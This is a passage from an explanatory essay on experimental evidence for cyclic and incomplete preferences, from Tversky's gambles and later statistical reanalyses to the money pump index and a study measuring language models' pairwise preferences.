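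The cycles depended on how far apart the gambles were in probability and prize. Tversky tested 36 other students in a single session on the original gambles and two variants. Thirteen met his selection criterion on the original gambles, but only six did when he made the differences in probability larger, and eight when he made the differences in prizes smaller.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of them and showed each one applicants with scores spaced to suit that student's earlier choices. Their choices were intransitive in about 31% of the triples of applicants. He calculated that his rule of ignoring small differences would produce 30%, and random variation around transitive majority preferences would produce 20%.

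### Stricter tests

Tversky's statistical test relied on an approximation that doesn't hold for this kind of hypothesis. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, only one participant's violation remained significant. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't include the possibility that people switch between rankings.

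Regenwetter and colleagues tested this possibility. For five options there are 20 triangle inequalities, and a set of choice probabilities satisfies all of them exactly when some mixture of strict rankings could produce it. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one participant's violations were statistically significant, although another's were close to the 5% threshold. Tversky's first participant violated six inequalities. For example, the proportions choosing a over c (0.70), c over e (0.60) and e over a (0.85) add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2. Yet with only 20 answers per pair, chance could explain violations like these (p = 0.34).

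They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes raised to 2007 prices. The gambles in the second set all had the same expected value, which should make them harder to compare, and the third set offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student significantly violated the triangle inequalities in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did so in the third set.

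This is weak evidence that cycles are rare, because the test may miss mild ones. In simulations, it detected 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce, but it would detect a smaller share of those that only just violate the inequalities. It did detect violations in four of the 12 birds in an earlier study.

Regenwetter and colleagues also criticize researchers who just count cyclic triples. Suppose someone prefers the higher of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except that they prefer 0 over 2. This creates one cyclic triple. If they instead make an exception by preferring 0 over 101, it creates 100, although in both cases reversing one answer would make the preferences transitive.

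#### The same percentages from different people

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles was underwhelming, but argues that the triangle inequality can hold even when every set of answers is cyclic. He illustrates this with an example in which two people each answer all three questions 100 times.

| | First person | Second person |
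|---|---|---|
| Sets of answers | 33 from A ≻ B ≻ C, 34 from B ≻ C ≻ A, 33 from C ≻ A ≻ B | 66 from A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, 34 from the reverse cycle |
| A over B | 66% | 66% |
| B over C | 67% | 66% |
| C over A | 67% | 66% |
| Transitive sets | 100 | 0 |

A ≻ B ≻ C stands for a full ranking, so the first person also prefers A to C. The percentages are almost identical, and both people satisfy the triangle inequality. To tell the two people apart, we have to look at which answers each gave together.

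Birnbaum asks each question twice in the same short session and assumes that the person's real preferences don't change during it. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, they contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who contradicts themselves 18% of the time therefore has an error rate of 10%. With an error rate for each question, we can estimate how often the person's real preferences were cyclic or transitive.

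The two methods make different assumptions. Regenwetter and colleagues treat a person's answers as independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities, but Birnbaum argued that their data didn't fit this assumption. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered that his tests of independence had unknown error rates and that the tests' results didn't replicate within participants. In Birnbaum's later experiment, 21 of the 22 participants tended to change their answers more between sessions that were further apart. We would expect this if their preferences changed gradually, and it counts against independent draws.

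#### Gambles built to produce cycles

That experiment used gambles from Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, who designed them on the same principle as the three dice. In one set, each gamble has three equally likely prizes in pounds:

- X: 15, 15, 3
- Y: 10, 10, 10
- Z: 27, 5, 5

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than gamble Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always chooses the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle: X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

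Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choices in such sets. When Birnbaum reanalysed their data from 100 people to allow for mistakes, he estimated that 11% of the patterns were cycles in the expected direction and 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. The evidence of cycles was statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. This group result could mean that a few people have cyclic preferences all the time or that many have them occasionally. To find out which, Birnbaum asked 22 people each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of them had significantly cyclic preferences at least some of the time, and 14 changed their preferences during the study.

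| Data | People tested | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's participants, retested by Regenwetter and colleagues | 8, selected from 18 | 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues' new experiment | 18 | 1 |
| Birnbaum's experiment | 22 | 7, at least some of the time |

We can't combine these results into one rate, because both the gambles and the tests differ. *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* (Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014) observes that studies reach different conclusions about transitivity depending on how they model the variability of choices. Of the three results, Birnbaum's is the strongest evidence that real cycles exist, because his method can separate them from mistakes and changes of mind. But the gambles he used were designed to produce cycles, so a third is probably far too high an estimate for ordinary choices.

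Response times provide some independent evidence. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so the times contain information that the choices alone don't. *Identifying non transitive preferences* applies this idea to two existing datasets and finds some cycles in each that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain.

### What cycles cost shoppers

An exploiter may not be able to make much money from a person whose choices contain cycles. In 2011, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the *money pump index*, which estimates how much someone could extract from a shopper's cycles, as a share of what the shopper spent.

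Economists infer a strict preference for the basket of goods a shopper buys over any that was strictly cheaper, but only a weak preference over any that cost the same. The standard test of consistency is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. Like strong acyclicity, it rules out cycles that contain a strict preference but doesn't require a comparison between every two baskets.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three shopping trips and three goods. The shopper buys basket 1 on the first trip, basket 2 on the second and basket 3 on the third. At the prices on each trip, the baskets cost:

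| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | **11** | 8 | 15 |
| Trip 2 | 7 | **9** | 8 |
| Trip 3 | 12 | 13 | **15** |

The numbers in bold are what the shopper paid. On the first trip they spent 11 on basket 1 when basket 2 cost only 8, so they prefer basket 1 and, on Kader's reading, would pay at least 3 to switch from basket 2 to basket 1. But on the second trip they spent 9 on basket 2 when basket 1 cost 7, so they would also pay at least 2 to switch from basket 1 to basket 2. An exploiter could charge for both switches and make 5. The shopper spent 20 on the two trips, so the index for this cycle is 5/20, or 25%.

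Two other cycles are possible:

- Baskets 2 and 3: the upgrades are worth 1 and 2, and the shopper spent 24, so the index is 3/24, or 12.5%.
- All three baskets, with 1 preferred to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1: the upgrades are worth 3, 1 and 3, and the shopper spent 35, so the index is 7/35, or 20%.

There is no cycle in the reverse direction, because the shopper couldn't afford basket 3 on the first trip and so didn't reveal a preference for basket 1 over basket 3. The average for the three cycles is about 19%, and the median is 20%.

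Averaging over every cycle soon becomes impractical, since 25 shopping trips allow over a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader's method puts the trips in a random order, checks a manageable set of cycles that this order generates, and repeats this for many orders. Cycles of some lengths turn up more often than others, so he weights each cycle by the inverse of how often it would turn up across all possible orders. The weighted average approaches the true average as the number of orders grows.

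Kader applied the method to the grocery purchases of 494 households, of which 396, or 80%, violated the axiom. Among these, the index averaged about 6%, with a median of 5.5% and a maximum of 28%. Counting only cycles of up to four purchases gave almost the same average, so longer cycles made little difference in these data.

So most households were inconsistent, but for most of them an exploiter could have extracted only a small share of what they spent. Nobody actually offered the households these upgrades, and they might have refused if they had known about the whole series in advance. Some of the cycles may also not reflect irrationality, since a household's tastes can change over time and different members may do the shopping.

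### Looking for gaps

Tversky's experiment couldn't detect gaps, because his participants had to choose. Regenwetter and colleagues used the same kind of question to make their results comparable, but they recommend that future experiments avoid it because they think it is unrealistic to rule out indifference or a lack of preference between gambles that involve complicated trade-offs. If people answer such questions more or less at random, their probabilities of choosing each gamble will be close to one half, and small samples will often contain majority cycles by chance.

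Preferences inferred from forced choices are always complete, as Nishimura and Ok note, so forced choices can't show that the person could rank every pair before we asked.

Letting people answer "indifferent" helps explain why they choose an option about half the time, but some will also give that answer when they can't compare the options. Experiments on incompleteness have dealt with this problem in several ways.

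In *Are Preferences Complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because they can take either option now and save the money. Like a souring, this cost should break a tie but may not close a gap. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that their participants' preferences were significantly incomplete. But someone with complete preferences might also pay to postpone if they expected to learn something useful in the meantime.

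In *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl let people choose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or leave the decision to chance. The known odds varied from question to question. Someone who has complete and transitive preferences and likes better odds can be indifferent at no more than one level of the known odds, since any change from there would break the tie. Indifference alone therefore can't explain why a person leaves the decision to chance over a range of odds. They may have a gap in their preferences, but they may also like randomising itself, perhaps because it protects them against the unknown odds.

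*Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to choose between real goods with people who could defer at a small cost. Those who could defer were more consistent in the choices they made. We would expect this if forcing people to choose turns some gaps into apparent inconsistencies, as it can with the cautious program. A simpler explanation is that people defer when they are most likely to make a mistake. Comparing consistency therefore gives less direct evidence of gaps than testing whether people will pay to avoid choosing between options they supposedly regard as equal.

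Nielsen and Rigotti, in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to rank gambles and allowed them to leave some pairs unranked. They estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and based payments on those estimates, which gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. About 40% of participants left some pairs unranked, but they didn't do so often. The rate was similar when the gambles had objective probabilities, so the gaps seem to come more from people's uncertainty about what they want than about what will happen. When participants had to choose, they were less consistent and reversed more of their preferences.

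Nielsen and Rigotti also estimate that up to 98% of participants indirectly revealed incomplete preferences. The difference between 40% and 98% depends largely on how much inconsistency we attribute to gaps. The 40% figure could leave out people who guessed rather than admit they couldn't rank two gambles, and the 98% figure could include people who just made mistakes.

### Language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a similar test on language models. They described two outcomes and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only two answers. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average.

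Larger models answered more decisively, and fewer of their triples formed cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided the answers, so their answers clearly have a lot of structure. A utility function with some noise describes them well and is useful for predicting what the models will choose when they have to choose.

Decisive answers don't show that the models' preferences are becoming more complete, though Mazeika and colleagues also treat them as evidence of this. If we forced the cautious program to answer and it always fell back on the cheaper flat, it would get a perfect score on both measures, but it would again choose neither A nor B as soon as we let it.

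Answers that split evenly are no easier to interpret, because the percentages alone can't distinguish between several explanations. A model that picks each of two outcomes half the time might regard them as equally good, or it might have a gap in its preferences between them. It might also always pick whichever outcome comes first in the question, which produces a 50% split when the question is asked in both orders.

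A better test would let the model answer "neither". It would then slightly improve one of the outcomes, twice if necessary, to distinguish a gap from a tie or from a failure to notice small differences.

We would also need to check that the model is comparing the outcomes at all, because its developers may have trained it to avoid certain subjects. We could ask it to choose between an outcome and an improved version of it. If it picks the improved version but returns neither when we pair either version with the other outcome, it behaves like the cautious program. If it returns neither every time, it may be declining to answer.
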